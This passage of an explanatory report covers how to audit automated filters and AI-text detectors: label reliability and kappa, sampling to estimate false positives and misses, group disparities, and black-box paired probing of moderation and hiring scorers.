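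*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* calculates a limit of this kind for software that predicts how safe a street looks in a photograph. In this 2026 paper, the reliability of a single person's rating, r, was only 0.138, on a scale where 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfectly repeatable. By a standard formula, averaging k ratings raises the reliability to

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

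With the study's average of 7.4 ratings per photograph, this comes to about 0.54. Even a perfect model's expected correlation with the average ratings would be at most the square root of that, about 0.74. The actual model reached 0.26, so noisy labels explain only part of its poor result.

More ratings help if raters disagree because of carelessness or chance, but if they hold different views, more ratings only measure the split more precisely. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) warns that observed disagreement mixes real ambiguity with labelling mistakes, and that estimates of the human ceiling depend substantially on the statistical method.

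Raw agreement can also look much better than it is. Suppose two reviewers each flag 20 of 1,000 items, but only 5 of these are the same. They disagree on 30 items and agree on 970, so their agreement is 97%, even though they agree on just 5 of the 35 items that either of them flagged. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

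Two people who each flag 2% of items at random would agree on 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.9608) / 0.0392, or about 0.23, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on whether a tweet was a scam more than 97% of the time, but kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages, partly because scams were rare. When they sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, kappa was 0.50, which is usually considered moderate.

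### How easy negatives inflate test scores

An auditor can make a filter look more accurate than it is by testing it on acceptable items that nobody would have questioned. Samory (2021), in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, measured this effect in 49 subreddits. Researchers usually train moderation tools to distinguish removed comments from comments that are still online, most of which no moderator has reviewed. Public logs let Samory also identify comments that moderators had reviewed and approved.

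These approved comments contained more anger, swearing and toxic language than unreviewed comments, and in these respects looked more like the ones moderators removed. Yet they received the best scores from other users. A moderator had to decide whether each one was an acceptable argument or an attack, whereas the unreviewed comments were mostly harmless chat.

For each subreddit, Samory trained a logistic regression on word frequencies, using equal numbers of removed and unreviewed comments. Its median accuracy was 74% on new comments of the same two kinds, but fell to 58% when he replaced the unreviewed comments in the test with approved ones. The classifier would have removed 54% of the comments that moderators had approved. Training on approved comments raised accuracy on the test with approved comments to 66%, still below the 74% on the test with unreviewed ones.

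These were simple classifiers, and a modern language model might do much better. But the test was easier than real moderation, because Samory had discarded every comment on which moderators took conflicting actions.

Easy cases can inflate a filter's measured accuracy, whatever model it uses. Suppose a test set contains 900 acceptable comments that are obviously harmless and 100 that are close calls. A filter passes 99% of the harmless ones and 46% of the close calls. It wrongly flags 9 + 54 = 63 comments, a false positive rate of 6.3%. If the auditor adds another 9,000 obviously harmless comments, the rate drops to about 1.5%, although the filter has not changed.

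A test can also leave out the difficult items on purpose. *Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need* (Cao, Domingo and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and Llama-2 on the rules of r/AskHistorians, a strictly moderated history forum, and excluded all borderline cases. Even so, precision or recall was below 70% for half of the rules. These low scores are informative because clear cases should be easy to classify, but high scores would have shown little about the decisions that moderators find hard.

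### When the reference labels are wrong too

Reviewers make mistakes, and an auditor who treats their labels as the truth will blame the filter for them. Suppose a filter errs on 2% of items and the reference labels on 5%, and the errors are independent. If every item is either acceptable or unacceptable, the filter and the label disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.019 + 0.049 = 0.068

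In 10,000 items, the auditor finds 680 disagreements between the filter and the labels. The filter is wrong in 190 of these and the label is wrong in the other 490. In another 10 items both are wrong, and she counts them as agreement. The measured disagreement is therefore 6.8%, more than three times the filter's true error rate of 2%.

If she knows how often the labels are wrong, she can correct for it. With f for the filter's error rate, e for the labels' and d for the measured disagreement, d = f + e − 2fe, so

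f = (d − e) / (1 − 2e)

This gives (0.068 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 2%, which is correct. But the result is sensitive to her estimate of how often the labels are wrong. If she estimates 4%, she gets 3.0%, and if she estimates 6%, she gets 0.9%.

The correction fails if the errors are correlated, which is likely when reviewers can see the filter's score. If they accept its decision without thinking on a random half of the items and judge the other half independently, disagreement on the first half is zero, and the overall disagreement rate falls from 6.8% to 3.4%. The filter still makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 items, but the labels expose 95 of them instead of 190. With e at 5%, the formula gives a negative error rate, which is impossible and shows that the assumption of independence was wrong.

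The labels' error rate has fallen from 5% to 3.5% because the filter in this example is more accurate than the reviewers. Showing reviewers the score can therefore be a sensible way to run the filter but still ruin an audit of it.

Experiments have found that people's labels shift towards a model's suggestions when they see them. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' labels matched a language model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 online workers labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations. Workers who saw a model's suggestions were no faster, but they were more confident and often adopted the suggestions. The same models scored significantly higher when the researchers used these workers' labels as the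 reference.

The suggestions may sometimes have helped people notice a theme they had missed, and people don't always accept what a model suggests. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), student annotators corrected many of the model's mistakes. But an auditor can't tell from the finished labels how much of the agreement is genuine.

Hiding the score doesn't guarantee independence either. A filter trained on a team's past decisions may share that team's blind spots. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is starting to use AI to help measure how much violating content its platforms carry. If the measurement and removal software were trained on the same labels, both may overlook the same posts.

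### A procedure for labelling

An auditor can have at least two people label every item without seeing the filter's score or each other's answers. The auditor should mix flagged and unflagged items so that their order doesn't reveal which were flagged. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) used five independent annotators who could not see any model's predictions and could answer "uncertain". If one annotator answered "uncertain" and another did not, the study counted this as a disagreement.

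The auditor also needs a "contestable" class for items on which competent people can reasonably differ. Disagreement alone does not make an item contestable, since one reviewer may have misread it. The auditor can ask both reviewers for their reasons and let them correct slips, while keeping their original answers for the agreement statistics. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which reviewers select every answer they consider reasonable. A reviewer who selects both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" marks the item as contestable.

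With more reviewers, she can use the size of the majority to judge how contested an item is. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) sorts items by whether all reviewers agreed, more than two-thirds did, more than half did, or half or fewer did. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) flags the quarter of items with the most disagreement for human review. That is reasonable for allocating moderators' time but works poorly for an audit, because a quarter of the items would count as contested however well the reviewers agreed.

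She should then report raw agreement and kappa, preferably for each kind of item, and give the filter's results both with and without the contestable items. Suppose reviewers agree on a label for 900 of 1,000 items, and the filter contradicts 18 of those labels. Its error rate on clear items is 2%. A third reviewer breaks the tie on the other 100, and the filter contradicts 45 of those decisions, which brings the error rate over all items to 6.3% (63 of 1,000). Readers need both rates, and need to know that a tenth of the items were contestable, because an operator would like to quote the 2% and a critic the 6.3%.

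The auditor must settle which cases are contestable before comparing the labels with the filter's decisions. Otherwise an operator could lower the filter's error rate by calling its most embarrassing mistakes contestable.

For contestable items, auditors can compare the model's probabilities with the distribution of human judgments instead of breaking ties. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying, takes this approach, arguing that the majority label is not a valid reference point when annotators disagree. If six of ten reviewers would reject a comment, a score near 0.6 represents their opinion better than a score of 0.99, even though both would lead to rejection at a threshold of 0.5.

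### Are there errors at all without criteria?

Someone might object that a filter can't make errors if nobody can state the criteria. On this view, its decisions match some people's judgments and differ from others', and calling the differences "errors" just takes one side.

People can share a standard without being able to write it down. If reviewers who work separately agree far more often than chance, they are responding to something in the items that a filter can miss. Some failures are obvious even to the people who set up the filter, such as when a moderator wants to ban a topic and the filter also blocks the word "entrenched".

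Written criteria would not remove disagreement. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people used written definitions of each class to sort images by how much cloud hid the view. When the reference label was "cloudy", only 21% of their votes matched it, and 59% were for the neighbouring class, "obscured". If a decision could count as an error only under a rule that everyone applied identically, no decision could count as an error under most written rules.

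Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, since a whole panel can share a prejudice. An auditor can say only that a filter erred by a stated standard, such as the judgment of three moderators in the field who had not seen its score. This claim is weaker than saying the filter was wrong outright, but others can check it by assembling a similar panel.

The objection is largely correct for contestable items. If reviewers split evenly over a post, calling the flag an error only shows which reviewers the auditor agrees with. The post's author can still complain that the operator flags nearly every close call, or flags close calls from one group of authors more often than from another. An auditor can investigate both complaints without deciding who was right about any single post.

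## Measuring error rates from a sample of decisions

Few auditors can label every item a filter handles, so most label a sample and estimate the error rates from it. The choice of sample determines which errors they can find, because false positives are among the items the filter flagged and false negatives are among those it passed.

Take again the filter that catches 90% of unacceptable items and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable ones. If it receives 10,000 items in a month and 200 are unacceptable, its decisions look like this:

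| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 474 flags (38%) are right. The false positive rate is only 3%, because it is the share of all 9,800 acceptable items that were wrongly flagged (294), not the share of flags that were wrong. The auditor cannot see this table. She knows only that the filter flagged 474 items and passed 9,526, and has to estimate the rest.

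### Why finding no misses proves little

Wrong flags are easy to find. If an auditor labels a random sample of 100 from a month's 474 flagged items and finds that 38 deserved their flag, the share of correct flags for the whole month is probably between 29% and 48%. With a little more effort, she could label all 474. Operators' staff often review flagged items anyway, and many, like arXiv's moderators, check little else.

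Misses are harder to find because they are so rare among the passed items, 20 in 9,526. A random sample of 300 passed items has about a 53% chance of containing none. Suppose hers contains none. The highest miss rate p that she cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one at which a sample of n items would still come up empty 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 300 items, p is about 1%, or about 95 of the 9,526 passed items, so the filter's true catch rate could be as low as 180/(180 + 95), or about 65%. An operator can therefore truthfully report finding no errors in a check of 300 passed items while its filter misses about a third of unacceptable items.

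A sample ten times as large would help, but the estimates would still be imprecise. If she labels 3,000 passed items and finds 6 misses, the month's total number of misses is probably between 7 and 41, and the catch rate between 81% and 96%.

The false positive rate hardly depends on how many items the filter missed. Once she has labelled every flag, the rate comes to 3.0% whether the filter missed 20 items or 95, because acceptable items make up nearly all of the passed ones either way. An audit can therefore measure the false positive rate quite precisely while the number of missed items remains very uncertain.

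### Sampling by score

An auditor can use the filter's scores to find misses while labelling fewer items. If the filter works reasonably well, many of its misses should have scores not far below the threshold. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the passed items into bands by score and samples each band separately. Suppose 500 passed items scored just below the threshold and contain 16 of the 20 misses, while the other 9,026 contain 4. She labels 100 items from the upper band and 200 from the lower. Each labelled item represents 5 items in the upper band and about 45 in the lower. If she finds 3 misses in the upper band and none in the lower, she estimates 15 misses in total.

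If she repeated this many times, her estimates would typically be off by about 15 misses, compared with 25 for a simple random sample of 300. A simple random sample would need more than 700 labels to be as accurate.

But she can rule out less, because even if she finds no misses among 200 items from the lower band, there could still be up to 134 misses there. The scores also help only with misses that the filter scored as doubtful. A chatbot-written paper that closely resembles human work may get a very low score, so she should not skip the lowest band to save money.

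### Outcomes that nobody sees

An auditor who relies on later events instead of a panel has the opposite problem. A lender must make a loan to learn whether the applicant will repay it. If the operator in the example rejects everything the filter flags, later events may reveal some of the 20 misses but almost none of the 294 wrong flags. An operator who retrains the filter on this evidence will see far more reason to make it stricter than to make it more lenient.

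One remedy is to release a small random share of flagged items and see what happens to them. Releasing 5% of the flags would let through about 24 items a month. About 9 of these would be unacceptable, on top of the 20 that the filter already misses. An auditor could estimate the share of correct flags only to within about 19 percentage points from one month's releases, but to within about 6 points from a year's.

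The operator has to choose which items to release at random, because staff who pick them will pick the ones that look harmless. It can release borderline items more often than high-scoring ones, as long as it records each item's chance of release and gives more weight to items that had a smaller chance when estimating the error rate.

Releasing flagged items is reasonable for advertising emails and most preprints, because a mistake does readers little harm. It would be reckless for malware or credible threats. In those cases, the auditor should have a panel judge the flagged items without releasing them, and accept that the panel may be wrong.

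### What appeals leave out

People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed is not an error rate. Dividing successful appeals by all decisions does not give one either, because it leaves out errors that nobody appealed. Suppose that 60 of the 294 authors with wrong flags appeal, and all 60 win. The operator could report that it had to correct only 0.6% of its 10,000 decisions, although 2.9% of them were wrong flags.

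According to the article *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*, an internal Facebook document from December 2020 reported that nearly half of the disabled advertiser accounts whose owners appealed had been closed by mistake. The share closed by mistake among all closed accounts could be much lower. If the operator decides appeals correctly, the number of successful appeals is a minimum for the number of wrong flags. In the example, the filter made at least 60 wrong flags, but the appeal figures don't show how many of the 234 authors who did not appeal were also wrongly flagged.

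### How an average hides a group

Suppose 490 of the 9,800 acceptable items come from one group of authors, and the filter wrongly flags 44 of them, or 9%. It wrongly flags 250 of the remaining 9,310, or 2.7%. The overall false positive rate is still 3%, so an operator who publishes only the average conceals that the filter is more than three times as likely to wrongly flag that group's work as other authors' work.

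A modest random sample would probably not reveal this. Among 1,000 items drawn at random, the auditor can expect about 49 acceptable ones from this group, of which the filter flagged perhaps 4. That is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, a range that includes the 2.7% for everyone else. She therefore has to sample a larger share of this group's items than of everyone else's. If she labels enough of them to find 400 acceptable ones, and the filter flagged 36 of those, the plausible range narrows to 6% to 12%.

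Checking many groups creates the opposite risk, of finding a gap that isn't there. If a filter treats 20 groups alike and the auditor tests each one separately at the usual 5% significance level, she has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The common Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.25%. It also makes real gaps harder to detect, so she should decide beforehand which groups matter most. She may have many to choose from. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors of AI-written text, covers race, gender, disability, economic status, age, school grade, dialect, formality, topic and political ideology.

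### AI-text detectors and non-native writers

Detectors of AI-written text illustrate these problems well because their false positives are unusually easy to identify. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so a detector that flags a text from well before that date is almost certainly wrong, and the auditor doesn't need a panel to decide the correct label. But old texts may not represent how people write now.

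In the best-known study, from 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays by people. As *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their next words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. Simplifying the eighth-graders' vocabulary led the detectors to flag more of their essays.

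The study's 179 essays are enough to establish a gap this wide, but not to show that it holds for other writing or other detectors. One group was also taking an exam, so native language was not the only difference between the two. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) argues that if detectors rate more regimented writing as more machine-like, part of such a gap may come from the conditions in which a group usually writes.

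*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 16 detectors and 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. The researchers examined four attributes: gender, race, economic status and whether the student was still learning English. Because this made 64 combinations of detector and attribute, they divided their significance level of 1% by 64. They also required the attribute to account for at least 5% of what their statistical model could explain about a detector's errors. Only 12 combinations met both criteria, and these showed no consistent bias toward advantaged or disadvantaged students. The main exception was English learners, whose essays most detectors flagged more often. For four detectors, this effect was significant and strong.

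Those four were mostly poor detectors. AUROC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the probability that a detector scores a random machine-written text higher than a random human-written one, so guessing gives 0.5. The detector with by far the strongest effect for English learners had an AUROC of 0.477. The most accurate detector, Desklib, had an AUROC of 0.994, and its average scores for English learners and other students differed by 0.001. That difference was statistically significant, as tiny differences often are in a sample of 40,000.

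Stowe and colleagues also set each threshold so that false accusations and misses were about equally common. A school worried about false accusations would want a stricter threshold for flagging and would accept more misses. A gap in error rates between groups can grow or shrink when the threshold moves, so an auditor needs to measure it at the threshold the operator uses.

### The same manuscript before and after editing

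Comparing groups of writers can't rule out that something other than language explains the gap. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing two versions of each manuscript, the original and one revised by a native-speaking editor. The editing company Wordvice, where one of the authors works, supplied both versions of 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers. The researchers ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions and used the documents from 2018 to 2022 to measure false positives.

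On the original manuscripts, the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for Log-rank, which scores how predictable each word is. The rate was 16.7% for MAGE, 25.2% for Fast-DetectGPT, and 93.1% for a detector built on the language model RoBERTa. A detector that flags every document is useless at that threshold, though its scores might still be informative at a higher one.

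Editing lowered MAGE's false positive rate to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's to 31.6%. If every detector penalised non-native English, making the English more native should have lowered all the rates. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers, so its results cannot show which detectors treat the two groups unequally. They do show that style can affect a detector's output even when the author and content stay the same.

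*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that detectors largely measure how typical a text is, and that no detector design can simply remove the resulting bias, because detectors also use typicality to recognise machine text. This explanation fits the older detectors well, but the evidence on current commercial ones is more encouraging.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the three admissions cycles before applicants could realistically have used ChatGPT, the commercial detector GPTZero flagged between 0.1% and 0.3% of essays as AI-written with high confidence. They found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or those who had taken an English test. At such low rates, they probably had only a few dozen wrongly flagged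 applicants to compare, too few to rule out a modest gap. Applicants to a competitive master's programme also probably write better English than most people learning the language.

Detecting a small gap between two groups' error rates can require a large sample. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran 59,947 Reddit posts through OpenAI's 2019 detector. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. A researcher needs about 16,000 posts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap of that size. Because the detector flagged short posts more often, Chambers and Kelley also tested posts cut to exactly 300 words. The gap remained, at 1.7% against 1.2%.

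The difference is statistically significant, but amounts to four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts. The group labels are rough because some people who post in autism forums aren't autistic, and autistic people also post elsewhere. This mixing would usually make a real gap look smaller. Some of the posts date from after 2022, so a few flags may have been correct. The study gives some support to complaints by autistic writers, but provides little evidence about the detectors schools use now.

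### Errors per essay and errors per person

A false positive rate can be measured per document or per author, and the two rates can differ several-fold. Each applicant in the admissions study submitted at least five essays. In the 2020 cycle, GPTZero wrongly flagged about 0.1% of essays but 0.7% of applicants, because each applicant had several essays that could be flagged. The average over all three early cycles was 0.8% of applicants.

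The error rate also depends on which verdicts count as flags. GPTZero and its competitor Pangram can label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. When Isley and colleagues counted mixed verdicts as flags, between about 3% and 12% of the early applicants had at least one flagged essay, depending on the detector, the year and how confident the verdict had to be. If a university licenses a detector because of its low error rate and then investigates every mixed verdict, its actual error rate will be much higher than the one it relied on.

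Whether a false positive rate of 0.8% is acceptable depends on what share of applicants used AI. If none did, every flag would be wrong. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. If its false positive rate was still 0.8%, at most one in 70 of those applicants was wrongly flagged.

### Commercial detectors that seem never to be wrong

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose that an institution first set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, and then measure how much AI-written text each detector still catches. They compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) with an open-source one on 1,992 excerpts from six everyday genres, such as news and restaurant reviews. BFI's research brief of the same title (2025) reports that the open-source detector misclassified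 up to 78% of human text. Only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. The business school Chicago Booth adds that all three commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words.

To show that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.5%, a tester needs about 600 human texts with no flags. The excerpts in this study could have been enough for the overall rate, but not for the rate in each genre. An even split would give only 332 per genre, and no flags in 332 texts is still consistent with a rate of 0.9%.

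The calculation used for the 300 passed items also applies to tests that report no false positives. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran 200 human texts through Pangram and GPTZero and reported a "zero false positive rate", but the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. The research organisation Epoch AI tested 495 passages from before 2022, and Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. The upper limit would be 0.6% if the passages were independent, but they came from only 99 authors. If a detector tends to treat all of an author's work alike, the sample is closer to 99 texts, and the upper limit is closer to 3%. These authors were also well known, so the result may not apply to students.

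In the same test, Originality.ai flagged 19 passages, or 4%, and 16 of them were fiction. Its false positive rate was about 10% for fiction and 1% for blogs and scientific writing, so the 4% average is much too low an estimate for a magazine that publishes short stories.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) provides the best independent evidence for a very low false-positive rate. Nakajima and Mizuno ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018, and it flagged one (0.02%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0005% to 0.11%). Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* claims a rate of 0.004% on academic essays, or 1 in 25,000, and compares this with the 0.51% reported by its competitor Turnitin. The PNAS result is compatible with Pangram's claim,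 but also with a rate more than 20 times as high. Confirming a rate of 1 in 25,000 would take about 75,000 human-written texts with no flags.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) used Pangram to help decide which of 969 position papers to reject for excessive use of AI. The organisers tested it on 159 papers from 2022, and it gave none of them a high score. That result alone is consistent with a false positive rate as high as 1.9%, which would mean about 18 wrongly flagged papers if people had written all 969. The organisers also relied on larger audits that found a rate below 0.1%, which would mean at most about one wrongly flagged paper.

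Neither figure is quite the one the organisers needed, because their rules allowed authors to use AI for copy-editing. They tested whether Pangram would flag permitted editing, using ten passages for each type of use. It flagged none of the proofread or lightly copy-edited passages, but with only ten of each, the true rate of false flags could still be 26%. The organisers reduced the risk from false flags by looking at the share of passages flagged across a whole paper. How much this helped depends on whether false flags tend to cluster in the same author's writing.

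### What detectors miss

A detector can keep its false positive rate low by missing more AI-written text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models rewrite human abstracts, then ran 400 rewrites from each model through the detector Pangram. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Its miss rate also varied by field, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. Authors who break the same rule therefore face different risks of being caught, depending on their field and the model they use.

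The study also included 23 detectors trained for it, one for each model, and each set to flag 1% of human abstracts. An institution that ran them all and acted on any flag would catch nearly every rewrite, but it would wrongly flag 11.9% of human abstracts. If the detectors' mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been about 21%. A single detector trained on rewrites by all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

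The prompts used to generate test passages can affect measured error rates as much as the model that writes them. Epoch AI found that the three commercial detectors missed at most 1% of passages that a model wrote from a simple instruction. When the model first saw five samples of an author's work and imitated the style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Originality.ai also did worst on human text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), however, found that Originality.ai caught more AI text than other detectors but also flagged more human text. Different test texts or detector versions may explain the disagreement.

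Nobody can measure misses in the admissions study, because no one knows which unflagged essays an AI wrote. Human readers' judgments are an uncertain substitute for that knowledge. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites an experiment in which five people who used language models daily made one error on 300 articles. But the experts in the study by Stowe and colleagues did no better than chance, with accuracies between 45% and 53%.

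These error rates also go out of date as chatbots, detectors and writers change. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on a company's earlier models. The detectors caught more than 85% of rewrites by most of the company's later models, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. On September 30, 2026, soon after they finished, Pangram retired the version of its detector they had tested. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a detector can lead some people to use AI more and then edit out the signs. An auditor should therefore report the detector's version and the test date with the error rate, and repeat the test when the detector or the popular chatbots change.

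### Leaked and published figures on content moderation

Outsiders know much less about the error rates of social media filters, because they usually cannot draw a random sample of a platform's decisions. The most widely quoted figure comes from documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. According to *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the digital rights group EFF, Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* traces the figure to an internal document from December 2020, but describes it as how often the algorithms wrongly flagged posts. A Facebook spokesperson called the figure wrong and said the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

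The two wordings allow very different readings. If the denominator is all nonviolent posts in Arabic, Meta's software was deleting more than three-quarters of ordinary conversation, which is hard to believe. The second reading, in which the denominator is the posts that the software flagged, is much more plausible, because 77% of a filter's flags can be wrong even if it rarely flags acceptable posts. Suppose that 10 posts in 10,000 promote terrorism and the filter catches 9 of them. If it also flags 30 acceptable posts, 77% of its flags are wrong, but its false positive rate is only 0.3%. Being wrong in 77% of flags would still be a serious failure, because most people whose posts the filter flagged would have done nothing wrong. One of the leaked documents, quoted in MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), contains the admission that "we were incorrectly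 enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic".

A difference in removal rates also doesn't establish a difference in error rates. The Intercept (2022) reported on a study by the consultancy BSR for Meta, which found that the company deleted Arabic posts about Israeli-Palestinian violence at a far greater rate than Hebrew ones, whether employees or software made the decision. The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it could have several causes. Meta may have wrongly deleted more Arabic posts, wrongly left up more Hebrew ones, or received different shares of rule-breaking posts in the two languages. To find out, an auditor would have to label both deleted and surviving posts in each language.

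Like arXiv's 88%, the catch rates that platforms publish under European law can be too high because the denominator leaves out misses that nobody noticed. In the running example, if users report only 5 of the 20 missed items, the operator will publish a catch rate of 180 out of 185, or 97%, when the true rate is 90%. A published catch rate is informative only if the platform also labelled a random sample of the posts it left up.

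Sampling by language also requires reviewers who can read each language. A 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, cited by York and McSherry, found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired few annotators who speak them. A filter trained on such labels is likely to make more mistakes in those languages, and an audit that uses labels from the same source will miss many of those mistakes.

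## Probing the filter from outside with chosen inputs

A random sample of decisions shows how often a filter errs, but usually not what it responds to. To find that out, an auditor can submit inputs she has written and see which ones the filter flags. She needs only query access, meaning she can submit inputs and see outputs but not examine the model. Some filters return a score, and others only a decision.

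### Changing one thing at a time

In a paired test, the auditor submits two items that differ in one respect and compares the results. The invented spam filter, which has a threshold of 0.8, gave the pharmacist's email a score of 0.55 and let it through. If she deletes the word "meeting" and resubmits the email, the score rises to 0.82 and the filter flags it. She then knows that this word kept the email out of the spam folder, although she has never seen its weight of −1.3.

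If she deletes "unsubscribe", the score falls only from 0.87 to 0.82, and the filter still flags the advertisement. An auditor who sees only decisions would notice no effect, even though the word has a weight of 0.4. A changed decision therefore proves that the difference mattered for that item, but a difference can also change the score without moving the item across the threshold. She can learn more by testing items that the filter only just flags or only just passes.

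Scores are much more informative. An auditor who has them can undo the final squeeze and recover the sum behind each score, known as the log-odds:

s = ln(score / (1 − score))

For the advertisement, s drops from 1.9 to 1.5, which reveals the weight of "unsubscribe" exactly. If the filter is a logistic regression with n features, an auditor can find every weight and the constant with n + 1 well-chosen queries.

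An auditor also needs controls, because some filters give different answers to the same input, and some react to almost any edit. Suppose that swapping one first name for another changes 12 decisions in 100. If swapping "big" for "large" changes 11, the 12 changes may have nothing to do with the names.

An auditor can also vary one feature step by step to find the point where the decision changes, but the result applies only to the item she started with. In the invented example of arXiv's style filter, cutting "the" from 70 to 55 uses per 1,000 words would make a typical physics paper an outlier. The same cut would make a paper look normal if it used "we" as often as computer scientists do.

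An auditor can also miss an effect by holding the other features at the wrong values. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, simulated patients whose risk of death rose only when two laboratory values were both high. In their formula, raising the first value from 2 to 8 adds about 1.6 to the log-odds if the second value is 8, but only 0.004 if it is 2. An auditor who varied one value at a time around a healthy patient would conclude that neither mattered.

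### Swapping identity words

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services that score text for hate speech or toxicity. The services came from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw, which runs Perspective API. The researchers took sentences that mentioned a minority group, swapped in the name of the corresponding majority group, and compared the scores. They used 34 words for minority groups, 25,738 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts.

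Most minority groups' names raised the scores, though often only slightly. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ people and appeared in every service. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above a threshold of 0.5. Names for Latino people mostly scored lower than "white". The differences were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, probably because a hateful sentence already scores close to the maximum.

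A paired test should not be used alone, because swapping one word can fail to reveal that a filter treats a group badly. Google's service flagged a great many harmless statements about Muslims, yet swapping the word "Muslim" made little difference to its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that other words in those statements, such as "Islam", may have been responsible.

A swap is a fair test only if both versions deserve the same decision. Hartmann and colleagues therefore chose neutral words and mostly short, explicit sentences, since a longer sentence may evoke a stereotype about one group but not the other. Such sentences make the result easier to interpret but are less representative of what people post.

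### Two queries per hiring decision

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, applies the paired test to one applicant at a time. The auditor submits an applicant's record and notes the score. She then changes sex, race and age group to the advantaged group's values, keeps education, working hours and type of employer the same, and resubmits the record. The method flags the decision if it changes.

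One applicant scored 28.1 and was rejected, but the same record with only the protected attributes changed scored 66.3, enough to advance. Each flag comes with a second record like this that gets the opposite decision. The applicant can show that record to the employer, and anyone with query access can repeat the test.

The itemised explanation is less reliable than the flag. It attributes 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, which account for only 21.5 of the 38 points. The totals differ because the explanation comes from a simpler linear model, not the scorer itself. Barach also reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the wrongly rejected applicants, compared with 6% if reviewers picked people by group. But the two queries already show exactly which decisions change, so a reviewer could review those directly.

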